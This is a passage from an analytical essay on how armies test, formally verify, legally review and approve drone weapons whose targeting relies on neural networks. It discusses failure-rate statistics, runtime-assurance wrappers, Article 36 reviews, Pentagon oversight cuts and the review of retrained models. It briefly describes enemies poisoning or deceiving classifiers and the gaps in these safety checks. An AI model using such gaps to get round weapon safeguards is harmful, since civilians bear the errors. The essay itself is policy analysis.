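A rule that a weapon's failure rate must be below 10% would therefore be easy to meet. A limit of 1 in 10,000 is far harder to meet, but not unreasonable. An army that launches 50,000 drones a year should expect about five failures at that rate, compared with 500 at a rate of 1%. A single failure during the tests raises the limit that they can establish to about $4.7/n$, so the testers would need some 47,000 trials instead of 30,000.

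Running 30,000 pictures through a classifier takes minutes but tests only the classifier. Simulating 30,000 flights is also quick, though the result then applies to the simulated world.

### What counts as a trial?

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, and testing on video can easily break that assumption. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second will record 600 pictures of a truck in a 20-second pass. These are not 600 independent trials, because a network that gets the truck wrong in one picture will probably get it wrong in the next. In the extreme case, a tester could show a frozen network the same picture 30,000 times and get the same correct answer every time, but this would show only that the network gets that picture right.

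The number of trials that counts also depends on which error is being tested for. If the drone makes 30,000 flawless flights but meets a bus on only 60 of them, the limit for buses is $3/60$, or 5%. Trumbull's imaginary drone, which mistook one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle, would almost certainly have failed this test. A drone that mistook one bus in fifty would have had about a 30% chance of passing.

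The most serious restriction is that the result holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Suppose all 30,000 flights took place in clear weather, but a tenth of the flights in the war will be in fog, where the drone fails 20% of the time. Its overall failure rate could then be

$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.2 \approx 0.02$

That is 1 in 50, or 200 times the limit that the tests established. The arithmetic in the clear-weather test was correct, but the test did not measure performance in fog.

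Testers can't try every combination of weather, terrain, traffic, enemy action and other factors. The Department of Defense guidebook puts their number in the billions to trillions. Even ten factors with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, and 30,000 trials would cover at most three in every million of them.

Testers of older weapons had the same problem, but they could use physics to predict results between the conditions they tested. If a shell flies correctly at 10 degrees and at 20 degrees, it will almost certainly do so at 15. The guidebook points out that a learned component may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts its outputs, so testers have less reason to assume that it will behave in untested conditions as it did in the tested ones on either side. The formula also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the drone will meet,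 but an enemy will try to create conditions that the trials did not cover.

The rule of three gives a valid limit on a machine's failure rate even if the tester doesn't understand how the machine works. Colijn and Podar's conclusion that it is impossible to control or measure what we do not understand is therefore too strong. They make a better, narrower point that people can't measure what they don't know to measure. For example, testers who haven't thought of fog won't schedule flights in it.

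According to the guidebook, complete testing before deployment is often impossible and many of the most damaging failures are very rare, so it recommends continued testing after an army has accepted the weapon. This is sensible engineering, but it is hard to reconcile with a strong precautionary principle, because some of the missing evidence would then come from using the weapon in war.

### Proofs about neural networks

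Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system has some property for every input in a defined set, even an infinite one. A toy network shows how this works. It looks at only two brightness values, $a$ and $b$, and calculates the margin by which "truck" beats "tank":

$m = \max(0,\ 2a - b) - 0.5$

In a photograph of a truck, $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.2, so the margin, $2a - b - 0.5$, is 0.5 and the label is correct. If camera noise can shift each value by up to 0.1, the lowest possible value of $2a - b$ is $2 \times 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.7$, and the margin is never below 0.2. The label therefore stays "truck" for all of the infinitely many combinations of values within that range. If the noise can reach 0.2, the lowest value is $2 \times 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.4$ and the margin falls to −0.1. The proof then fails, because the network labels a picture with both values at 0.4 as a tank.

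Verification software computes such ranges for a real network layer by layer. The ranges soon become wider than the true ones, because the calculation ignores many of the connections between the numbers. When they are too wide to prove anything, the software splits the problem into cases, such as whether one unit of the network outputs zero or a positive number. Each split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, a 91-digit number, so the software must rule out most of them without checking each one.

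Developers of these tools compare them in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine additional sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams submitted tools the following year. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines range calculations with case splitting and runs on graphics processors.

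A tool that can handle a large network may still prove little about it. The ACAS Xu networks in the 2026 competition, which are designed to stop aircraft from colliding, have 300 units each and take only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. With so few inputs, a proof can cover a broad range of situations, such as every case in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Another set uses VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters. For an image classifier, a tool typically tries to prove that the label of one particular photograph will stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount.

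A proof that an image's label will stay the same if its pixels change by less than a set limit rules out some deliberate deception, because an attacker who stays within that limit can't change the label. It doesn't show that the original label was right. If the image shows a truck, the proof also doesn't cover the same truck from behind or under snow, since these change the pixels far more than the limit allows. To prove that a drone will never label an ambulance as a tank, someone would first have to define mathematically which images show ambulances. Nobody knows how to do that, which is why developers use neural networks for the task.

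Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. Even a proof may not describe exactly what happens inside the drone, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while processors round their numbers. In earlier verification competitions, the organisers allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that slightly broke a problem's limits, so one tool could prove that a network had a property while another got credit for showing that it didn't. In 2026 the organisers required every input to lie exactly within the limits. They still tolerated errors of up to 0.0001 in the outputs, but a counterexample that relied on this tolerance could no longer count against a tool that had proved the property.

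### Fences and timers

Engineers can prove something useful about the drone without analysing the network if they place a small hand-written program between the network and the motors and allow it to overrule the network's commands. The Department of Defense guidebook calls this runtime assurance and describes the program as a deterministic "wrapper".

Suppose the drone must not leave a marked area. It flies at no more than 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to turn back, and its measured position may be wrong by 10 metres. The wrapper checks the position ten times a second, so the drone can move 2 metres between checks. If the wrapper takes over whenever the measured distance to the boundary is less than 40 + 10 + 2 = 52 metres, the drone can't leave the area. None of these numbers depends on the network, so the proof holds even if an enemy has poisoned the network or it steers straight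 for the boundary at full speed.

A timer is even simpler, because a circuit that disarms the warhead after 15 minutes needs a working clock but no information about the drone's position.

These proofs have assumptions too. An enemy who sends false satellite signals can make the position wrong by far more than 10 metres, and a strong tailwind can lengthen the turn. The network must also be able to reach the motors only through the wrapper. But engineers can list these assumptions and test each one, which they can't do for everything that might confuse an image classifier.

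The guidebook warns that a safety boundary becomes difficult to define, and to check in real time, when it involves many variables. The wrapper can easily check whether a drone is inside a set rectangle, but to keep the drone away from civilians it would have to recognise them, and for that it would need a classifier of its own. The rectangle limits where the drone can make a mistake, but it can't prevent the drone from hitting an ambulance inside that area.

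### Does computability theory make prediction impossible?

There is also a mathematical argument that testing and proof are bound to fail. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stops if the checker predicts that it won't. The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

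In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Rice's theorem therefore rules out a procedure that could determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever output an order to fire at an ambulance. A proof may still be possible for a particular weapon's software.

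*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) applies Turing's result to armed drones. In its scenario, terrorists have sabotaged the software of self-driving cars. The army's drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the autopilot program and are meant to use deadly force only if the program is malicious. Englert and colleagues prove that every such drone must fail to identify the right choice in some cases, even though it can inspect the whole program, and even if every program it inspects is guaranteed to finish quickly.

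That objection is sound against anyone who promises a machine that can vet all possible software, or one that always acts ethically, but it doesn't rule out predicting the behaviour of a particular weapon. A government needs a proof only about the program it is being asked to buy, and it can turn down any weapon that comes without one. Engineers can also write a program so that it is easy to check, as they would with the wrapper.

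A frozen image classifier is also a bounded system. It performs a fixed number of operations on each picture, and the number of possible pictures is finite. A picture of 640 by 640 pixels has 1,228,800 colour values, so if each can take 256 levels, there are $256^{1{,}228{,}800}$ possible pictures, a number with almost three million digits. A computer could in principle run the network on every one and list those it labels as tanks, so Rice's theorem does not apply to the question of which pictures get that label. Checking them all would take too long for any computer, but verification software is designed to find shortcuts. A timer that ends the flight after 15 minutes puts a similar bound on the whole flight, because the video contains a finite number of pictures.

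Englert and colleagues accept that a program can answer such questions correctly for some programs, and they leave open whether the impossible cases are rare and artificial. They recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. An army could follow this advice today for a fence or a timer. It could not do so for the classifier, because nobody can write a specification that defines an ambulance in pixel values, and this is a much more practical obstacle than Rice's theorem.

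### Who runs the tests?

In the United States, developers test a weapon first, and the armed services then run operational tests under realistic conditions. A Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees these operational tests for major programmes. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam.

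The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, issued the Department of Defense manual in December 2024. Under the manual, testers help write the contracts with manufacturers so that the testers can get the training data and trained parameters. But the manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because test procedures for these are not yet mature, so it doesn't cover a drone that learned to steer and attack by trial and error in a simulator. The September 2025 guidebook, from a different Pentagon office, covers a wider range of systems, but it is only advisory and contains no claim that its methods are sufficient.

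On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at DOT&E. The Department of Defense's memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilian posts and said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

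The size of the cut depends on which count of earlier staff is used. Breaking Defense reported 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, while Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reported 94 employees. A breakdown by area from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, adds up to 89 posts before the cut. It shows 30 posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, so the office has recovered some staff.

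GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors they had to take on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO reports that the oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the removed programmes had been cancelled or merged, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight.

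Many newer weapons were never on the list. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for prototyping and fielding, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). DOT&E staff worry that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests.

The services still test their own weapons, and former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. But a second opinion is especially valuable for learned behaviour, because the service that wants the drone may unintentionally choose favourable test conditions. An outsider is more likely to ask how many of the 30,000 flights encountered a bus.

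Congress responded with a law that requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. In the August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued that the department was not meeting this requirement and asked for the cuts to be reversed. They also objected that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. For decades, the public had been able to learn from these reports which weapons had failed their tests and why.

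## What do legal review and official approval add?

A bad test result protects people only if someone with the power to refuse the weapon acts on it. Military lawyers can act on it when they review whether the weapon would be lawful, and senior officials can when they decide whether to develop it or send it to the troops. A treaty requires most states to carry out the legal review, but approval by senior officials depends on each government's own rules.

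### A legal review, step by step

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines this wording in detail.

The duty to carry out a legal review begins when a weapon is first studied. It applies, for example, when a defence ministry pays a university to find out whether a drone could search for tanks by itself, though a light review is enough at this stage. The review becomes more thorough once engineers start building. If the ministry buys a finished drone abroad instead, it has to carry out its own review and can't rely only on the manufacturer's assurances or another government's findings.

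Reviewers next have to decide what belongs to the weapon. Sensors and software count as part of it if they are integral to the attack. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because it goes from identifying a rocket to shooting at it without interruption. By the same reasoning, the drone's neural network is part of the weapon even if it runs on a server far away. Other equipment may count as a "means of warfare" if it directly affects an army's ability to attack. Buchan puts Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in this group because they suggest targets to human analysts. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so such software might not get an American legal review.

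The reviewers then look for a treaty that specifically bans or restricts the weapon, as the 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers. If they find none, they turn to general rules, such as those against unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate weapons. For a drone with an ordinary explosive warhead, most of this is easy. The hard part is judging whether an army can direct the drone at military objectives, which depends on the network.

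Lawyers disagree about whether reviewers must also apply the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where treaties are silent. If the clause were a separate standard, it would weigh heavily against weapons that target people without human control. Buchan thinks state practice doesn't support treating it as a separate standard, and sees it as an aid to interpreting other rules.

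The evidence in a legal review includes test results, computer models, technical specifications and studies of the injuries a weapon causes. Reviewers don't have to be engineers, but they must understand how the network was trained and what the tests covered. Buchan worries that a good test record without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". That is too pessimistic if the trials were a fair sample of the conditions in which the weapon will be used, because thousands of flawless trials are unlikely to be luck. The missing explanation matters more for conditions the trials left out.

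The reviewers can reject the weapon, approve it or approve it with conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers could give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to the circumstances in which it worked. Approvals of older weapons often carry conditions too. Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, whom Buchan quotes, suggest that reviewers of a mortar might advise against firing it at targets among civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk.

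Article 36 does not specify how certain reviewers must be when, for example, the drone's failure rate could be anywhere between 1% and 30%. In Buchan's view, technical experts must satisfy the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may have to limit the weapon to defence or to stable surroundings, require direct human control, or refuse it. This comes close to the strong precautionary principle. The word "determine" in the article gives it some support, since a state that can't tell whether a weapon would be lawful has arguably not determined anything. But other states are free to read the article less strictly, and a reviewer can reach a firm conclusion on weak evidence without breaching any stated standard of proof.

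### When software does part of the commander's job

Reviewers traditionally leave out the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, because compliance depends on the particular attack. When they review a rifle, for example, they don't assess how well civilians will be recognised, because that is the soldier's job. In the tank-hunting drone, the network does part of that job, so reviewers who ignored it would miss the weapon's main legal risk.

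In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), Colonel Copeland, who directs operations and international law in the Australian Defence Force, proposes adding a "functional review" of the tasks the software performs. For the drone, reviewers would start from the rule on distinction and set how reliably the network must follow it. They would describe the roads where the army plans to use it, obtain the network's performance data and run realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and enemy tactics. They would also decide how much control the operator needs and who is responsible for what. They might find that the drone is lawful on a desert road used only by the enemy's army but unlawful on a road with farm traffic.

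The hardest part of the review is deciding how reliable the weapon must be. A human attacker has to make a reasonable, good-faith judgement, and no treaty sets an equivalent error rate for a machine. Reviewers could show the same 1,000 vehicles to the network and to trained gunners, but a lower error count would not necessarily show that the network meets the human standard. If the gunners mislabelled 20 vehicles and the network 10, the network's ten might all be ambulances that the gunners would have recognised, and every copy of the drone would make the same ten errors.

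Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, would rely even more on design and testing. Hua argues that the law shouldn't require a person to approve each attack by future weapons that learn in use. It should be enough that the weapon will obey the law of war with reasonable predictability, a test Hua takes from the military lawyer Alan Schuller. Where feasible, programmers should also make the weapon choose the course most likely to be lawful. Human control would then be most meaningful during design, testing and verification.

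Hua argues that an operator's power to override the weapon can cost lives. For example, the weapon might plan a strike that would kill ten civilians, and the operator might switch to a target that looks safer but has more civilians nearby. (In Hua's version the second strike kills fewer than ten, which must be a mistake, because the argument then fails.) The evidence that a machine would judge better comes mainly from AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and far surpassed human players. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could learn from millions of correctly scored games. Nobody can count civilian deaths that reliably during a war, and training would have to use a substitute measure. Article 57 also requires an attack to be cancelled if the target turns out not to be military, and removing the override would make that harder.

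A more useful part of Hua's proposal is that developers should test a weapon with different operators in each battlefield scenario. Some people trust a machine even when it is obviously malfunctioning, while others may interfere when it makes a correct but surprising choice, so a weapon that is safe with one crew may be dangerous with another. A reviewer who sees only the network's error rate would miss this problem.

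### Two approvals in the United States

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I and reviews weapons as a matter of policy. The ICRC argues that the duty to ensure respect for the law of war requires legal reviews anyway. Buchan partly agrees, but thinks this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36 because it requires a review only shortly before an army fields a weapon, and only of whether the weapon complies with the law of war.

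The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

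Before development, the officials mostly look at the design and plans. The weapon must let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the design must account for the risk to anything that is not a target. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Before fielding, the officials need evidence that the weapon works under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it. They must also confirm that lawyers have completed their review and that somebody is monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

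The tank-hunting drone would need both approvals, because the directive doesn't treat a type of tank as a specific target. If a pilot first chose a particular formation of tanks, the drone would be semi-autonomous and exempt. Weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they engage only objects and an operator supervises them. Supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles are exempt too, as are some weapons that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against objects.

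Under these rules, a gun that shoots down drones over a base could reach troops without senior review. According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks drones and aims firearms at them automatically. If Bullfrog also fired by itself under supervision, it would probably qualify for the exemption. The exemption makes sense for weapons that shoot at objects near a defended position, but those objects can include aircraft with people in them, and an operator has the least time to correct a mistake during a sudden attack. In 2003, a Patriot battery, a defensive system with a crew, shot down a British Tornado jet.

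The Department of Defense directive requires the services to minimise failures. It defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", not eliminating risk by never attacking. This is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable. The three officials could accept a failure rate of 1 in 100 for one weapon and require 1 in 10,000 for another without outsiders knowing.

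In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive both senior reviews at the request of any official who conducts them. The waiver doesn't cover the separate requirements for testing and legal review. The services can't avoid senior review by calling a weapon a prototype, because the directive counts any weapon available for operational use as fielded. Independent testing still has a similar gap, because the Pentagon's test office oversees few of the fast-track programmes.

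Outsiders can't tell how strict the senior reviews are. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or any that did had received a waiver. When asked again at a briefing in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The review requirement may have deterred the services from proposing bad weapons, or it may have had no effect, and the public record doesn't show which.

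### What changed in Washington in 2026

The 2023 directive probably still applies in December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. In July, JURIST quoted the directive's definition as current doctrine. In the same month, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions, which suggests the Pentagon had not replaced them. Reports of the Pentagon's orders that autumn do not mention the directive.

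Recent orders put pressure on the people who apply the rules. In June 2026 President Trump told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Around the same time, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned weapons who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

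On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that it requires officials to treat delays in handling requests for these weapons as operational risks. A joint task force will store technical data and hazard assessments for use in all the safety reviews. The memo also aims to cut the time for a separate approval, the "authority to operate", from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed their tests.

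A corrected version of the guidance followed on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) says that officials must record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's top lawyers through the task force's legal adviser. The new version also dropped a sentence about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel.

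Sharing test data could make reviews faster without making them weaker. Recording the risks of delay is also fair, because an undefended base may lose people to a drone attack, and the European Commission's version of the precautionary principle requires officials to compare acting with not acting. But in the record Vincent describes, officials must report a risk if they refuse a doubtful weapon and not if they approve it. This shifts the burden of proof onto the person who wants more evidence, the reverse of the strong precautionary principle. The effect on senior review is probably small, since many counter-drone weapons are exempt from it anyway, and the pressure falls mainly on the safety and legal reviewers.

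The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could matter more. Hegseth announced it on 30 September as a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should be able to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

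Directive 3000.09 would cover the new command because it applies to all combatant commands. It requires the service secretaries, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of defense agencies to submit weapons for senior review. A new command that developed or bought weapons itself would not be on that list, so the Pentagon would have to add it or leave unclear who must ask for approval. The new command would also have a strong interest in fielding drones quickly, which makes it more important that the officials who approve them work outside it.

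### Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia have both joined Additional Protocol I, which requires them to conduct legal reviews. The British defence ministry said in 2016 that it reviews equipment even when another country's forces already use it, and reviews it again after any change in its use or capability. British reviewers also consider how the law may develop. Buchan suspects that this is meant to avoid wasting money on weapons that a new treaty would soon forbid.

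Australia has published more about autonomous weapons in particular. Its April 2024 guide extends legal review over a weapon's whole life. Lawyers advise the designers at the start, decide whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in war, and monitor it in service. They can find a weapon generally lawful "but with the following employment considerations". The guide includes Copeland's functional review. In March 2024, he said the armed forces would try it out over the next 12 to 24 months.

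Under the American directive, senior officials must personally approve the weapon, and they can refuse it even if it is lawful. Australia gives its lawyers a larger role once a weapon is in service. For weapons with learned behaviour, a country should probably combine senior approval with this larger role for lawyers. Lawyers are well placed to judge whether the conditions of approval satisfy the law, but how much risk to accept for a military gain is a political decision.

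### A retrained network may behave differently everywhere

All these procedures approve a particular weapon as it was on a particular day. At a symposium in May 2025, military lawyers and engineers discussed what happens when a weapon changes after approval. In their scenario, the enemy put tyres on its tanks and the weapon's sensors stopped recognising the tanks, so engineers had to update the software. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, report in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that forces may need such updates within hours.

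With hand-written code, an engineer could add a rule about tyres and check which other rules it affects. Retraining a network on pictures of tanks disguised with tyres may adjust all its parameters, including those that help it recognise buses. The retrained network may find these tanks but also label a truck carrying tyres as a tank.

A lower average error rate can hide new errors. Suppose the old version mislabels 20 of 1,000 stored test pictures. The new version corrects 12 of those errors and makes 7 new ones, for a total of 15. The error rate has fallen from 2% to 1.5%, but all seven new errors could be pictures of ambulances that the old version labelled correctly. Testers who compare the two versions picture by picture will see this within minutes, provided the stored pictures include ambulances.

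Flight tests take longer. If testers fly 20 trials a day and engineers update the network daily, each version gets 20 trials. Even if all 20 are flawless, they rule out only failure rates above about 14%. With weekly updates, the limit is about 2%. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take five months of trials, and no version would last that long. Trials of earlier versions are still useful evidence about the airframe and the fuse, but they are much weaker evidence about the new network.

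Whether the tyre update would need a new review depends on whose rule applies:

| Rule | What triggers a new review | Would the tyre update count? |
|---|---|---|
| British practice (2016 statement) | Any change in use or capability | Probably, since the drone now finds tanks it used to miss |
| Buchan's reading of Article 36 | A material change | Depends on how much the behaviour has changed |
| US Army regulation | A modification by soldiers that substantially changes intended use or anticipated effects | Probably not, since the drone is still meant to hit tanks |
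| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures that differ substantially from those approved | Only if the change falls outside what the officials approved |

A separate Pentagon rule requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, so even in the United States the army regulation doesn't by itself determine when a review is needed. Buchan's examples are easier than the tyre case because anyone can see whether the weapon's function has changed. A lighter drone that uses less fuel needs no new review, but defensive software that engineers modify to attack enemy networks does. Retraining leaves the weapon's function on paper the same and changes only its errors.

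### Each change, preset triggers or an expiry date

Reviewing every change is the most cautious option, but lawyers who must approve a new version every day will have little time to examine each one. McKee and Colclough describe the US Army's central review office as a "single point of failure" that can't keep up with wartime innovation. They propose letting legal advisers in army units write preliminary reviews, or having headquarters approve a base system and regional commands approve its modifications. They also suggest a fast-track board that uses AI to sort cases. Local lawyers would know more about the enemy's latest disguises, but they would work for the commander who wants the update, and they might have nobody who could compare the new version's errors with the old one's.

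A government could instead decide at approval which changes will require a new review. For the drone, the triggers might be a new class of target, a new region, or any civilian vehicle in the stored pictures that the old version labelled correctly and the new one labels as a tank. An update that set off none of these triggers could go to the troops the same day. Directive 3000.09 already does part of this by listing substantial changes and requiring monitoring, but it leaves the meaning of "substantially" to judgement, which a numerical trigger would not. The campaign organisation Article 36 (2016), working with Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, drew on other fields of regulation to suggest similar procedures for automatic ongoing review and for further review when new evidence of harm appears.

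Preset triggers have two weaknesses. They detect only what somebody thought to measure, so test data without ambulances will never reveal errors in recognising ambulances. And a trigger based on evidence of harm works only after the weapon has harmed someone and the harm has been reported, and reporting is difficult behind enemy lines.

The third possibility is an approval that expires, say after six months, unless the army shows that the weapon still meets its conditions. This catches changes in the weapon's surroundings even when the network is unchanged, for example if the enemy has repainted its trucks or refugees have begun using a road that was empty before. It also puts the burden of proof on the army at each renewal. An expiry date alone is too slow for software, because 26 weekly updates could pass before a six-month approval ran out. It is also easy to extend routinely during a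 war.

It is probably best to set triggers in advance for reviewing updates, and to give approvals an expiry date to cover everything else. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders favour review throughout a weapon's life, as Australia does. Buchan replies that Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change or a change in the state's legal obligations. Buchan may be right about what the treaty requires, but reviewers can't know whether a retrained network has changed materially until someone has tested it. So even on Buchan's reading, each version needs some check, although engineers could do most of it without lawyers.

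A weapon that learns during use is even harder to review, because its behaviour can change without the release of a new version that could trigger a review. Periodic reviews would prevent unlawful behaviour only if reviewers could predict everything the weapon might learn before the next review. For most such weapons, this would require tightly restricting what the weapon can learn.

Under the Department of Defense directive, a weapon can be approved for fielding only if testers have demonstrated that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible safeguard, since a drone that mistakes ambulances for tanks should not have to wait months for a correction. But the same ability lets an army replace the network that officials approved with one they have never seen. The directive requires tests after changes to ensure that "critical safety features have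 not been degraded". A timer or a boundary would clearly be such a feature, but the network's ability to recognise an ambulance might not be, depending on how the service had defined the term for that weapon.

### How much can a state's own review be worth?

Article 36 binds more than 170 states, but fewer than 20 were known to review new weapons in 2019, according to a figure Buchan cites. The true number may be higher, because some states may review weapons without saying so. Sanders and Copeland (2020) acknowledge in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that state practice is limited and that no standard methods exist. They still consider reviews critical for stopping unlawful weapons and restricting unreliable ones, if states do them properly. That condition is least likely to hold for a country that buys cheap drones abroad and has no reviewers of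 its own, because it will in practice depend on what the seller tells it.

Most reviews are also secret. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learned that a weapon's network can't recognise tanks with tyres on them could put tyres on its tanks. But secrecy also hides careless reviews and prevents one country's reviewers from learning from another's mistakes. France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures, and Australia's guide shows that a state can publish its method without revealing its weapons' weaknesses. A ministry could go further and publish how many weapons it reviewed, restricted and refused each year. This would show whether its reviewers ever reject a weapon, while revealing very little to an enemy.

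The reviewers also work for the government that wants the weapon. Shortly before the Pentagon gave up deliberate blinding, American military lawyers concluded that it was legal. Buchan answers that reviews protect the state from liability and its soldiers from prosecution, so a ministry has its own reasons to be careful. This argument is convincing for an obviously unlawful weapon, but less so for a drone that occasionally kills foreign civilians in places where investigators rarely go, because the ministry is then unlikely to face liability.

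In its 2016 briefing, Article 36 also concludes that national reviews are not enough to deal with autonomous weapons, though improving them is worthwhile. It suggests improvements such as independent bodies to enforce compliance and clear political accountability for the results. Few governments would open their test data to foreigners. Governments would more easily accept a national body outside the defence ministry with clearance to read the data, and it would still be independent of the people who ordered the weapon.

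The last difficulty is that reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, not possible misuse. Without this limit they would have to reject almost everything, since soldiers can misuse any weapon. But an army may test its drone for desert roads and then, when the front moves, send it into a town. Conditions of approval are meant to prevent this, and the American directive requires commanders to use weapons in line with their testing and approval. The conditions help only if they reach the officer who launches the drone and are worded so that the officer can apply them. An officer at the front could follow "not within two kilometres of a village" but would struggle to judge which environments are "similar to the test data".

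Normal use should also include what the enemy is likely to do, and deception is normal in war. Buchan mentions an attacker who alters the appearance of a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military vehicle. No army would call attacking a school bus a normal use of its drone, but reviewers need to consider deception that could cause such an attack if they are to assess the weapon under realistic conditions.

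### A supplier's own condition

A manufacturer can set limits on a product before government lawyers review it. Anthropic did so in early 2026 when it refused to let its model Claude power fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by ordering Claude out of all military systems.

By refusing, the supplier in effect imposed a burden of proof on its customer. This can be defended because the company that trained a model usually knows more about its failures than a military lawyer reviewing it for the first time, and the company doesn't answer to the commander who wants the weapon. It can also build the limit into the product, whereas a condition in a legal review depends on soldiers reading and obeying it.

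A defence ministry can fairly object that an elected government, not a contractor, should decide how a country defends itself. The public can no more examine the company's judgement than it can a secret legal review, and the company may change its mind when a large contract is at stake. The Pentagon could also stop using Claude and look for a supplier without the same condition, so it did not have to disprove Anthropic's concerns. Even a refusal by every maker of large language models would not have covered the small image classifiers that many drones use to find their targets, because engineers can train those without any of these companies.

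## What do limits on targets, place and time achieve?

An army that can't predict well how a weapon's neural network will behave can still limit what the weapon may attack, where it may search and for how long. The ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described such controls in a joint report that SIPRI published in 2020. Their purpose, according to a passage quoted by the news site Verdict, is to "help reduce or at least compensate for the unpredictability" of autonomous weapons. "Compensate" is more accurate, because these limits don't change the network itself.

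### The proposed limits

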